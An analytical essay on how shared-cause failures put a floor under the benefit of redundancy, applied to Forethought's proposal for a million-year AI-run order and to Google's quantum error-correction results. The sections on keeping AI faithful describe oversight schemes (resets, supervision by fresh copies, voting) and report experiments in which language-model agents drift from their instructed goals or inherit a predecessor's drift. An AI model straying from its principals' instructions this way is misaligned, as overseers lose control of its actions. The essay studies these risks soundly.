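# Correlated and Common-Mode Failures as a Limit on Civilizational Stability Built on Redundancy

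## Why extra copies are expected to make failure rare, and how shared causes break the rule

Redundancy means having more copies or channels than a task needs, so that some can fail without the whole system failing. A hospital keeps a generator in case the grid fails, and an archive stores its master files in several cities. Engineers use probability theory to calculate how much spares improve reliability, and proofs from the 1950s show that enough spare parts can make a reliable machine out of unreliable components. The same mathematics now supports claims about the very distant future, most directly in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that institutions run by AI could keep their values fixed for millions of years.

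A civilization's chance of losing every copy of the records, laws and systems it depends on falls exponentially with the number of copies, provided the copies fail independently. If even a small share of their failures comes from a common source, the chance falls with the first few copies and then stops falling.

### Copies that fail independently

Suppose each copy fails with probability q in a given period, such as a year. If failures are independent, meaning that one copy's failure does not change the chance that another fails, the probabilities multiply, and all n copies fail with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.01, a single copy has a one in a hundred chance of failing within the year, while five copies have a one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) chance of all failing. Redundancy is attractive because each extra copy adds only its own cost but multiplies the risk of losing every copy by q.

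That figure covers one year, but a civilization's long-term survival depends on the risk over all its years. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates this for an owner who promptly replaces each lost copy from a survivor. If the number of copies n is fixed and each has a chance q of being lost in a period, the chance of surviving t periods is (1 − qⁿ)ᵗ, which falls towards zero as t grows. Slowly adding copies is enough to prevent this. If the number of copies grows logarithmically with time, at a high enough rate, the risk per period shrinks so quickly that the sum of the risks stays finite, and the chance of surviving forever stays above zero.

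The required growth is very slow. With q = 0.01 again, an archive could start with five copies and add one each time its age multiplies by fifty, which means adding a sixth in year 50, a seventh in year 2,500, and an eighth in year 125,000. Its chance of ever losing every copy would be about one in a hundred million.

### Votes, and machines made of unreliable parts

One surviving copy is enough only if its owner can tell that it is sound, and damage often leaves no sign. If three copies of a record disagree about a digit and nobody knows which has changed, the usual answer is to take the majority. When each copy is independently wrong with probability q, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, and a majority of five with probability 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵. At q = 0.01 these come to about 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Five copies are therefore more likely to fail when a majority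 must be right than when one survivor is enough (10⁻⁵ against 10⁻¹⁰), but the error of a vote still falls exponentially as copies are added, provided q is below one half. Above one half, the majority is wrong more often than a single copy. Condorcet's jury theorem, on the accuracy of large groups of voters, rests on the same arithmetic.

The component that counts the votes can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) took up this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He imagined a network of simple switches, each of which misfires with probability ε. If a switch takes the majority of three inputs, each wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When this step is repeated many times, the error probability settles a little above ε if ε is below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, the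 error probability drifts to one half and the output carries no information.

A network that ends in a single switch can never be more reliable than that switch. Von Neumann got round this by sending each message along a bundle of many lines. The bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its lines are active, and as a no if at most 7% are. After each operation, further switches combine lines from across the bundle and push it back towards unanimity, so that small errors do not pile up. For switches that misfire once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculated that the chance of a malfunction was 2.7% with 1,000 lines, 4 in a million with 5,000, and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000. The exponential rule therefore holds for computation as well as for storage.

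People often describe the redundancy required as modest, and relative to the size of the circuit it is. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) states that a circuit of n perfect parts can be replaced by one with on the order of n log n unreliable parts, so the overhead per part grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. But the absolute numbers were large. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run eight hours between errors, and he called the technique impractical for the technology of the time. Raising the 14,000 by a quarter, however, would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

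All of this assumed that the switches misfire independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that this was a simplification, and that it would be much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network. Even in the idealized design, errors could be correlated, because lines that branch from the same switch carry the same error. The design therefore had to shuffle the lines before each new vote. Without the shuffling, a machine could store errors and keep repeating them.

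The mathematics requires slightly less than strict independence. Gács proved a related theorem for a row of identical computing cells, assuming only that for any set of k places and times, the chance of errors at all of them is at most pᵏ, where p is small and the same for every set. Mildly correlated errors can meet this condition, but a cause that strikes everything at once violates it because its probability stays fixed while pᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows.

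### Adding a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, several copies fail from one shared cause. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, defines common-mode failure as a common-cause failure in which the copies fail in the same way. The difference matters when the copies vote on an answer. Disagreement between copies that fail in different ways warns of a fault, but the vote is unanimous and gives no warning when they all return the same wrong answer.

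The simplest way to put a shared cause into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes as the first model that analysts applied to such events in practical risk studies. It divides each copy's failure probability q into two parts. A share β, the common-cause fraction, belongs to events that strike all copies together. The remaining share, 1 − β, belongs to troubles of the copy's own. All n copies are lost if the shared event happens, with probability βq, or if each of them fails separately, with probability ((1−β)q)ⁿ. Ignoring the tiny overlap, the chance that all fail is

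((1−β)q)ⁿ + βq.

The first term shrinks as before and soon becomes negligible. The second does not contain n, so it sets a failure floor, a level below which adding copies cannot lower the chance of failure. The results below use q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, meaning that one failure in twenty is shared.

| Copies | Chance that all fail, independent failures | Chance that all fail, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
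| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.0005 |

The second copy provides nearly all the benefit of redundancy here. Five copies leave a risk of about 5 in 10,000, five million times what it would be if the copies failed independently, and a hundred copies do no better. In this model, adding copies can reduce the risk from that of a single copy by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. Majority votes have the same limit, since an event that corrupts every copy also corrupts most of them.

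Even a very small β greatly raises the chance that every copy fails. The MIT lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten copies and q = 0.01. If one failure in a hundred is shared (β = 0.01), the chance of losing all ten rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴.

### Where shared causes come from

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedures separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism, meaning whatever carries that cause to several components. Couplings can be spatial (equipment in the same room), functional (equipment fed by the same line) or human (equipment that the same people designed, installed or maintain). Moving copies far apart weakens the spatial couplings and may leave the others untouched. For a civilization's copies, six kinds of shared cause matter most:

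- Physical events such as earthquakes, floods and explosions destroy whatever lies within their reach, and a large enough event reaches every site.
- Common supplies of power, fuel, cooling or spare parts can fail or turn out defective, and everything that depends on them then stops.
- Code that is identical in every copy contains identical bugs, so an input that crashes one copy crashes them all.
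- A specification with a mistake in it can put the same mistake into programs that separate teams have written.
- Training can give people or AI systems the same blind spots, which is why Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, warn that language models working as a group "are not independent voters".
- The update or repair channel, which exists to keep the copies sound, can deliver the same fault to each of them in turn.

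Some of these causes are harder to guard against than others. The MIT notes rate a loss of electrical power as easy to anticipate and, in a system designed for it, easy to mitigate. Material flaws, design flaws and incorrect training get the lowest rating for both, and they usually have no warning signs. Hidden faults are especially troubling for a plan that relies on copies, because any copy made before someone finds the flaw will contain it too.

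The calculations for long survival depend on replacing lost copies, but Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the system that detects the losses, or the one that replaces the copies, may itself be faulty. They suggest several independent management systems, with a further system to replace those that break, so that the whole grows slowly like a tree. But they expect that flaws in the architecture, together with outside events that affect all copies identically, will limit any such scheme. Past that point, they write, there is "no further advantage in expanding" it.

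### How low the floor can be

Redundancy can still make failure very rare, because the floor is the product of q and β, and mathematically either can be extremely small. Better copies reduce q, and weaker couplings reduce β. If only one failure in a million were shared, the floor in the example above would drop from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

Whether a given floor is low enough depends on how long the copies have to last. If 5 in 10,000 is a yearly risk, everything is lost after 2,000 years on average. That would satisfy most archivists, but it is far too short for an order meant to last a million years. A 90% chance of lasting that long requires a floor of about one in ten million per year. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that the copies can last forever only if the shared risk keeps shrinking towards zero. A defender of the copying strategy can reasonably reply that lasting a million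 years is a much weaker requirement, and that a low floor is enough to meet it.

A second defense of redundancy is that real shared events often spare some copies, whereas the beta-factor model assumes they spare none. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fraction r of the copies always survive or fail together while the rest fail independently. The tied group then counts as a single copy, and the chance that all the others fail still falls exponentially as their number grows. Even if 90% of the copies were tied together, having ten times as many copies would restore the original protection. On this view, the number of copies that share a cause hardly matters as long as a few are immune to every shared cause. I find this the better way to frame the disagreement, because it replaces a vague worry about correlation with the definite question of whether any cause would make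 every copy fail.

Nuclear plant records show that common-cause events do not always disable every redundant component, so U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedures warn that the beta-factor model tends to overstate the risk beyond three or four copies. A rival model tended to underestimate how often large groups failed together. In that model, a shock hits the whole group but disables each component only with some probability p, so the chance that it disables all n still falls as pⁿ. Analysts therefore added a second type of shock, called lethal, that disables every component, which restored a floor on the probability of total failure that extra copies cannot lower.

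There is very little data on shared-cause failures in large groups. IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, notes in a safety standard that the basic model fits a pair of redundant items, and that the adjusted values used for larger voting groups rest on conjecture, not empirical data. A civilization with thousands of copies would be far outside even that range. A floor of one in ten million per year would not show up in a few decades of records from a few hundred sites, so anyone who claims a floor that low has to argue for it by examining each cause separately.

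## A proposed AI-run order built to last millions of years

The fullest case for stability through copying is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, written by Lukas Finnveden with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that most of the world's economic and military powers could, if they agreed to, use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons or preserve reverence for one religion.

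The authors claim that such an order is feasible. They say little about how likely anyone is to build one, and they think some versions would be catastrophic. They call an institution stable if an imaginary observer who had watched millions of similar civilizations would give it a very high probability of lasting a very long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that an AI-run order could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could last that long while stagnating completely, and one willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid value changes fairly easily. Over billions or trillions of years, it might meet aliens, and it would have to leave Earth and face physical events that nobody can yet predict. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year society is possible. They regard the weaker claim, that such a society is at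 least 20% likely to be possible, as fairly robust.

The authors are fairly confident that the values could be stored and outside disruption fended off, but less certain that AI systems would stay faithful to the stored values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

Past regimes are a discouraging precedent. Hitler's Reich, for example, was planned to last a thousand years but lasted twelve. Forethought attributes such failures to invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and revolt. A world government would face no invaders, and software need not die. It is unclear how much avoiding leaders' deaths would help. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China,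 but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without aging the average dictator would rule only four years longer.

### Storing values and scattering the copies

Written records of people's values leave out too much to settle new cases. For example, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose preserving values by storing whole minds. These could be emulations of human brains, if someone learns to make them, or AI systems that had spent a long time working out with the founders how each principle applies in edge cases. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a stored mind and ask it.

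A mind held as software is a string of digits, so anyone can copy it exactly and repair it by majority vote among the copies. Error-correcting codes are as reliable as simple repetition but need less storage, only a small constant multiple of the original. For computation, the proposal relies on von Neumann's method of taking a vote after each step.

These methods work on discrete data, which almost all AI systems already use, and they assume that errors are somewhat independent. Forethought considers this a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. If a meteor hits a computer, no encoding will save the data inside it.

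An institution can protect itself against larger accidents by keeping copies of its data, its AI systems and whatever else it needs for recovery in many distant places. Such accidents are rare and usually obvious, so the institution can replace each copy as soon as it is lost. On this account, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could destroy every copy.

"AGI and Lock-in" has answers to both natural disasters and human enemies, though weaker ones. Natural disasters threaten civilization mainly by raising enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and an AI civilization with other sources of energy could wait that out. Against human enemies, a dominant institution could if necessary assign a loyal AI to watch each person. The paper estimates that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. Its main uncertainty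 is cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralized world might cause worldwide problems in a centralized one. Such a hack would be a common-cause failure, and the risk of one grows as the institution becomes more uniform, which also makes it easier to run.

### Keeping AI systems faithful to the stored values

An intact record of the founders' values does not guarantee that the AI systems in charge will act on it. They have to learn about a changing world, and learning may shift what they want. Finnveden says in the online discussion of Forethought's summary that if their goals were stored in a separate file that learning could not change, redundant copies of the file would preserve those goals. But humans seem to store values in intertwined habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and AI may do the same. Most of the proposed safeguards are for AI that stores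 values this way, which is the harder case.

Resets are the simplest safeguard. An AI system whose task needs little background can return frequently to a state that its operators have thoroughly tested. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the U.S. Constitution. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an extreme version in which virtual worlds full of digital people are programmed to reset whenever any key feature changes.

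A mind that keeps forgetting cannot do some kinds of work, such as research that may need years of accumulated context. For these jobs, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervision by copies that have spent much less time on the subject. These supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could block catastrophic ones and would have to approve each new design.

Voting deals with any remaining random drift. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, and the institution follows the majority. If there are too many possible answers for a vote, a few systems propose plans and the others vote on whether each plan is safe. The authors compare this to the military rule that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. They claim only that voting deals with drift that is "effectively random".

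Two of the problems Forethought concedes involve shared causes of failure. The first is that anyone who tests an AI by showing it a dangerous argument may be exposed to the argument too. Forethought answers that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset, but this works only if the argument leaves a few testers unaffected. The second is who interprets the founding values. If each part of the institution had its own interpreter, their interpretations might diverge and lead to conflict, so Forethought leans towards a central one. It acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure, and suggests using several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

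### A billion years with twenty-five copies

The economist Philip Trammell asked how much storage this would take. In the discussion of Forethought's summary, Finnveden answered with a calculation for an institution that wants to preserve a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error.

He assumed that the institution services its hardware regularly and replaces it as it wears out. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which he thought better storage could reduce considerably. The computer stores N copies of each bit, uses the majority value in every calculation, and resets all N copies to that value once a day.

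- With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without an error.
- With three copies, the majority is wrong only if two flip on the same day, which has a daily probability of about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, a given bit fails with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, however, so there would still be a million errors or more.
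- With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

Finnveden then added larger accidents, such as an earthquake that shatters a drive or a technician who erases a file while meaning to copy it. He supposed five sites, each with a 0.001 chance of losing its data on any given day, or about one loss every three years. Staff notice each loss and replace the copy within a day. All the data disappears only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has probability 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A billion years contains 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance of getting through all of them is

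exp(−10⁻¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 99.96%.

Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites makes twenty-five copies. Trammell wondered whether a civilization that devoted 24/25 of its storage to spares would be weaker against its competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would need this many copies, so the spares would take up little storage.

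The arithmetic is correct, and the result meets the target with room to spare. Finnveden noted one risk from correlation, which is that the voting circuits could link the errors of different copies. Avoiding this might require N to be somewhat above five. He assumed full independence in the calculation for the five sites.

### The same five sites with a shared cause

Now suppose that a fraction β of each site's losses occurs at all five sites at once. By the beta-factor formula, the chance of losing everything on a given day becomes ((1−β) × 0.001)⁵ + 0.001β. The first term is still about 10⁻¹⁵, and the second is larger once β exceeds one in a trillion.

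| Common-cause fraction β | Average time until total loss | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 trillion years | over 99.9999% | 99.96% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 250 billion years | 99.9996% | 99.6% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 billion years | 99.96% | 69% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 million years | 69% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 270 years | practically zero | practically zero |

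To keep the risk below 1% over a billion years, β has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which means that fewer than one accident in 36 billion can be shared. The limit is this strict because a site has an accident every three years, or about 365 million in a billion years, and a single shared one is enough to end the order. Over a million years, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Adding a sixth site would not change these limits.

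Applying β to these accidents is a modelling assumption, and a defender of the proposal can fairly object to it. The beta-factor model makes shared losses a fixed proportion of all losses, but earthquakes, fires and dropped drives have a limited reach. An earthquake in Chile does not have a one-in-a-million chance of also destroying archives in Norway, Kenya and Japan. For sites on different continents, simultaneous loss from such causes may be far rarer than any value in the table implies, and β for them could be practically zero.

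On that view, the rate of worldwide events must be estimated separately from the rate of local accidents. This is more realistic, but it does not relax the requirement. To keep the risk below 1%, events that destroy every site can happen no more than about once in 100 billion years on average if the order is to last a billion years, or once in 100 million years if it is to last a million. Distance between sites helps meet that standard for physical damage. It helps much less with another of Finnveden's examples, a file erased by mistake, if the mistake comes from maintenance software that all five sites run.

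### Drift that a vote removes, and drift that it confirms

Value drift can occur even when no data is lost or corrupted. Error correction ensures that a machine carries out its program exactly, but it provides no way to check whether the program will reach a conclusion the founders would have rejected.

A hundred identical minds that receive the same new evidence and reason from it without error will all reach the same conclusion. They will vote for it unanimously even if the founders would have hated it, and hardware checks will find no fault because there is none. Better error correction makes dissent even less likely, since it removes the stray errors that might have led one copy to disagree. Resetting a copy does not help if it has to see the same evidence to judge the case.

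A majority vote among copies removes random drift, which pushes them in different directions or affects only a few at a time. It does not remove systematic drift, in which an experience, an argument or a flaw in reasoning moves most copies the same way. Suppose each judge on a panel errs independently with probability 1% in most cases, but one case in a thousand contains an argument that misleads 90% of judges. A single judge then gets about 1.1% of cases wrong. A panel of 101 judges almost never errs in the ordinary cases and almost always errs in the misleading ones, so its error rate is one in a thousand, and a larger panel would do no better. In the misleading cases the panel does worse than a single judge, who would resist the argument one time in ten.

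Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in a footnote that redundancy "can easily get rid of uncorrelated errors", and they propose other safeguards for correlated ones. One is to give each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, something is wrong. This would catch an argument that persuades only when it comes first, but not one that persuades every copy in any order.

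Their better safeguard compares minds before and after they hear the argument. A copy that has not heard it receives a short, faithful account of what the exposed copies now want to do, and objects if this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. This check can catch systematic drift because the judge did not have the experience that caused it. But a summary that leaves out crucial information can make a good decision sound terrible. The authors therefore say the institution would need either a strict definition of "faithful" or judges with a very high bar for objecting. A high bar lets small changes through, and a fuller summary exposes the judge to more of the argument that misled the others.

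Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, gave an example of what might get through. In the discussion of Forethought's summary, he imagined a civilization that has locked in the goal of maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would be twice as efficient. The argument actually exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning that is widespread throughout the civilization, and the new design maximizes something else. Keeping values in a separate file would not have helped, because the stored goal is still intact and the error lies in how every mind applies it.

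Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that it is an open question how reliable a civilization's continued thinking about its values would be, although it can repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that competent civilizations aiming at the truth would probably succeed, partly because it is hard for many open-minded people with unlimited time to stay wrong forever. That hope is reasonable for a society open to changing its mind, but less so for an order designed to prevent change. Finnveden said he would be more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

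Forethought suggests that an order meant to run no risk at all could avoid the dangerous inputs, if necessary by halting philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocks every argument able to exploit a flaw in the filter's own reasoning. Finnveden answered that the order could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none working on anything resembling ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai also pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so the ban might have to extend to engineering.

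Experiments have already observed systematic drift in present-day AI agents. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language models, found that all the agents tested tended to stray further from their instructions when a task required adapting over a long period and their environment pushed against the goal. The study linked this partly to pattern-matching, because as the record of earlier events grew, the models became more likely to continue the patterns in it.

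*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these tests with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages pushed it to favor low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini and showed them the record of its drifting decisions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the original goal.

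The stakes were simulated, each test had only ten runs, and stronger models have since appeared. GPT-5.1's performance also suggests that the weakness is not inherent in language models. Even so, the result matters for the plan to reset AI systems. A fresh copy that takes over a long-running job has to read the record its predecessors left, and in this experiment the drift was passed on through that record. A panel of fresh copies reading the same record would all be exposed to the same influence.

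*Drift No More?* (2025) found that language models' drift levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level it reached. If this held over much longer periods, an institution could keep drift within limits by repeating its instructions. But voting among copies would not remove a small, constant bias that they all share.

### Whether large governing systems rot

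The economist Robin Hanson doubts stability for a different reason. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he warns that global institutions may rot, gradually losing the ability to function and adapt even if nobody attacks them and no part breaks.

Hanson's clearest example is software, which programmers change again and again to add features or suit new hardware. Each change tends to tie together previously separate parts, which makes the next change harder. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but the owners almost always end up throwing the program away and writing a new one. In Hanson's view, legal systems also become more tangled with age, and reforms that simplify them, like the emperor Justinian's, happen only occasionally. He also points to the rise and fall of empires and the slower growth of older firms. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer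 and colleagues, which he describes as showing that ancient states decayed with time.

Groups of competitors often improve while their individual members decline, as when species evolve though organisms die, or industries innovate though firms stagnate. A world government has no outside competitors, so Hanson asks whether it would resemble a biosphere or a single aging organism. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he rejects the idea that immortality would bring stable values, since software is already immortal and yet "consistently rots".

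This evidence is suggestive, and Hanson presents his main conclusion as a question. Some of the evidence counts against it. He notes that firms become sluggish as they age but do not seem more likely to die. Rot is also not universal, since some generalist species have kept adapting for eons. Hanson suspects that preventing rot in these species has required large and continuing sacrifices over their evolution.

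Copying an institution in its current state preserves its rot. Restoring an early version can cure the rot, and Hanson relies on this remedy himself. In an Overcoming Bias post about decay, he recalls predicting that emulated human minds would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that copies of fresh scans of young people would replace them. But a fresh copy lacks everything its predecessor learned. It can fully replace its predecessor only if the world still resembles the one it was made for, or if it can relearn the job without becoming fragile in the same way. The laws, records and machinery around it have also aged, and restoring a mind does not simplify them.

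The best answer available to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is to combine resets with stagnation. Hanson argues that complex systems rot as they adapt to changing conditions. Forethought points out that a completely stagnant civilization would need little continual learning, so it would have little to adapt to, and its early versions would remain useful. Hanson's own exceptions support this, since he says that the software teams who report halting rot mostly have small and simple systems, stable surroundings or an extraordinary budget for redesign. A dominant AI-run order could keep its surroundings stable and fund the redesign. But an order that stops developing technology too early might never be able to leave Earth, although that does not matter for the first few hundred million years.

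Rot might also leave the order standing. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that global structures able to suppress dissent could persist for a very long time even when badly decayed. That would be bad for anyone living under them, but it would still count as lock-in. Rot threatens survival when it affects the maintenance that the copies depend on. Finnveden's 99.96% requires staff to replace a lost site within a day. If a decaying organization took a hundred days, each site would have roughly a one in ten chance of being lost in that time, and all five would be lost together after about 27,000 years on average, even if their accidents were independent. Thirteen sites would restore the original odds, but only if the organization noticed that its repairs had slowed and could still build the other eight.

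## Google's quantum memories: error correction that stops at a floor

Quantum computers offer a direct test of how far redundancy can reduce failures. Their basic units, called qubits, fail so often that useful calculations depend on error correction, and the computers run so fast that engineers can observe billions of rounds of it in an afternoon. Google Quantum AI has measured failure rates down to about one in ten billion per round. Over part of that range, the failure rate fell exponentially as the team added qubits, which is what theory predicts for independent failures. On two generations of chips, the rate then stopped falling because some events disturbed many qubits at once.

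### A majority vote without reading the votes

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Google makes its qubits from superconducting circuits cooled to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Two kinds of error affect them. A bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A phase flip, which has no equivalent in ordinary memory, changes the relation between the 0 and the 1 in a qubit that holds a combination of both.

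The simplest protection against bit flips is the repetition code, which stores one value in a row of qubits, as 00000 or 11111, and takes the majority. Reading the qubits directly would destroy a quantum state, so the chip compares neighbors and records only whether they agree. If the third of five qubits flips, it disagrees with the second and the fourth, while the other neighboring pairs still agree. Either the third qubit has flipped or the other four have. The decoder, the software that interprets the comparisons, chooses the explanation with fewer flips, which gives the same answer as a majority vote. The chip repeats this round of comparisons, called a cycle, about once a microsecond.

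A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of single errors that can turn one valid pattern into the other. For a repetition code, this is the number of qubits that hold the data. A code of distance 5 can correct any two errors, and one of distance 7 any three. Each step of two in distance therefore means that one more error has to coincide before the code fails. If errors are independent and each has probability p, the failure rate per cycle is roughly proportional to

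(p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2).

Here p_thr is the threshold, the error rate above which larger codes do worse than smaller ones. Below the threshold, each time the code distance increases by two, the failure rate falls by the same factor, Λ, which is about p_thr/p. If Λ is 8, five such increases make failure about 30,000 times rarer.

A full quantum memory has to correct phase flips as well. The surface code does this with a square grid of qubits, but it needs 1,249 qubits at distance 25, while a repetition code needs 49. Google therefore uses repetition codes to study failure rates that its surface codes cannot yet reach.

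### A first floor near one in a million

The Google team reported a test of a distance-25 repetition code in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022). They ran 500,000 trials of 50 cycles each, and the code failed at a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle. A single high-energy event affected 0.15% of the trials and caused most of the failures. Without those trials, the rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. These figures imply about 40 failures, all but about four of them in the roughly 750 trials the event affected. The surface codes on the same chip failed in about 3% of cycles, too often for anyone to notice a cause this rare.

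The team already had particle strikes in mind as a likely cause. *Resolving catastrophic error bursts from cosmic rays in large arrays* (McEwen, Faoro and colleagues, 2021) had recorded their effects on a similar chip. The researchers put 26 qubits into their higher-energy state, waited a microsecond, counted how many appeared to have lost their energy, and repeated this every 100 microseconds. Usually about four did, and the counts matched a model in which each qubit erred independently. But about once every ten seconds the count jumped, in one case to 24, and took 25 to 30 milliseconds to die away, long enough for more than 25,000 cycles of error correction.

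The particles come from cosmic rays and from traces of radioactive material near the chip. One strike can deposit billions of times the energy that separates a qubit's 0 from its 1. The energy spreads through the chip as vibrations. Electrons in a superconductor travel in pairs, and the vibrations break some pairs into loose particles called quasiparticles. Each qubit contains a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two pieces of superconductor. A quasiparticle that crosses the junction can absorb the qubit's energy and turn a 1 into a 0. In one event that McEwen and colleagues tracked, errors began around the point of impact and spread across all 26 qubits within about a millisecond.

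Bursts like these cause only a small share of the errors in individual qubits. Even if every burst in the 2021 experiment had been as bad as the worst, together they would have added less than 2% to the ordinary errors. Bursts dominate the failures of a large code because the code corrects scattered errors almost perfectly but cannot correct a burst that covers the chip. The same burst would also hit any qubits added to that chip.

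### Blocking the path from radiation to the qubits

Moving a chip underground makes strikes rarer, but radioactive material in the device and its packaging still causes some. Google's engineers targeted the coupling, the path by which one strike reaches many qubits, rather than the root cause. *Resisting high-energy impact events through gap engineering in superconducting qubit arrays* (McEwen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, called gap engineering.

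It works because a quasiparticle needs more energy to exist in a thin film of superconducting aluminum than in a thick one. If the film on one side of the junction is thin enough, a quasiparticle on the thicker side needs more extra energy to cross than it could take from the qubit. It normally cannot cross, so the qubit keeps its energy.

The researchers tested this on a chip with 12 qubits in a checkerboard pattern. Six had a film 15 nanometers thick on one side of the junction, which made the step much higher than the qubit's energy. The other six had a 30-nanometer film, which made the step too low. Because all 12 were on the same chip, they went through the same impacts, 154 in 6,000 seconds of measurement. The six weakly protected qubits all erred at once about a hundred times more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The six strongly protected ones showed no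 effect from the impacts. They also kept working when the researchers shone light on the chip to create more quasiparticles than a large impact does.

This is strong evidence, since the two groups shared a chip and differed mainly in the thickness of one film. McEwen, Miao and colleagues concluded that, with their method, particle strikes no longer stood in the way of large quantum computers, though they advised keeping other defenses. But their impact test measured only energy loss. Under the light, they had also seen quasiparticles shift the frequencies of the protected qubits, and they presented this shift as an effect researchers could now measure.

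### A second floor from the same source

Google used gap engineering in its next generation of chips, Willow. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports 20 million trials of a distance-29 repetition code, each 1,000 cycles long, for a total of 20 billion cycles in 5.5 hours. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in distance divided the failure rate by 8.4. The team also added errors on purpose to test the formula. At distance 15, halving the rate of detected errors made failures about 250 times rarer, close to the predicted 2⁸, or 256.

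Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the failure rate levelled off near 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. If the factor of 8.4 had held, a distance-29 code would have failed about three million times less often than a distance-15 code.

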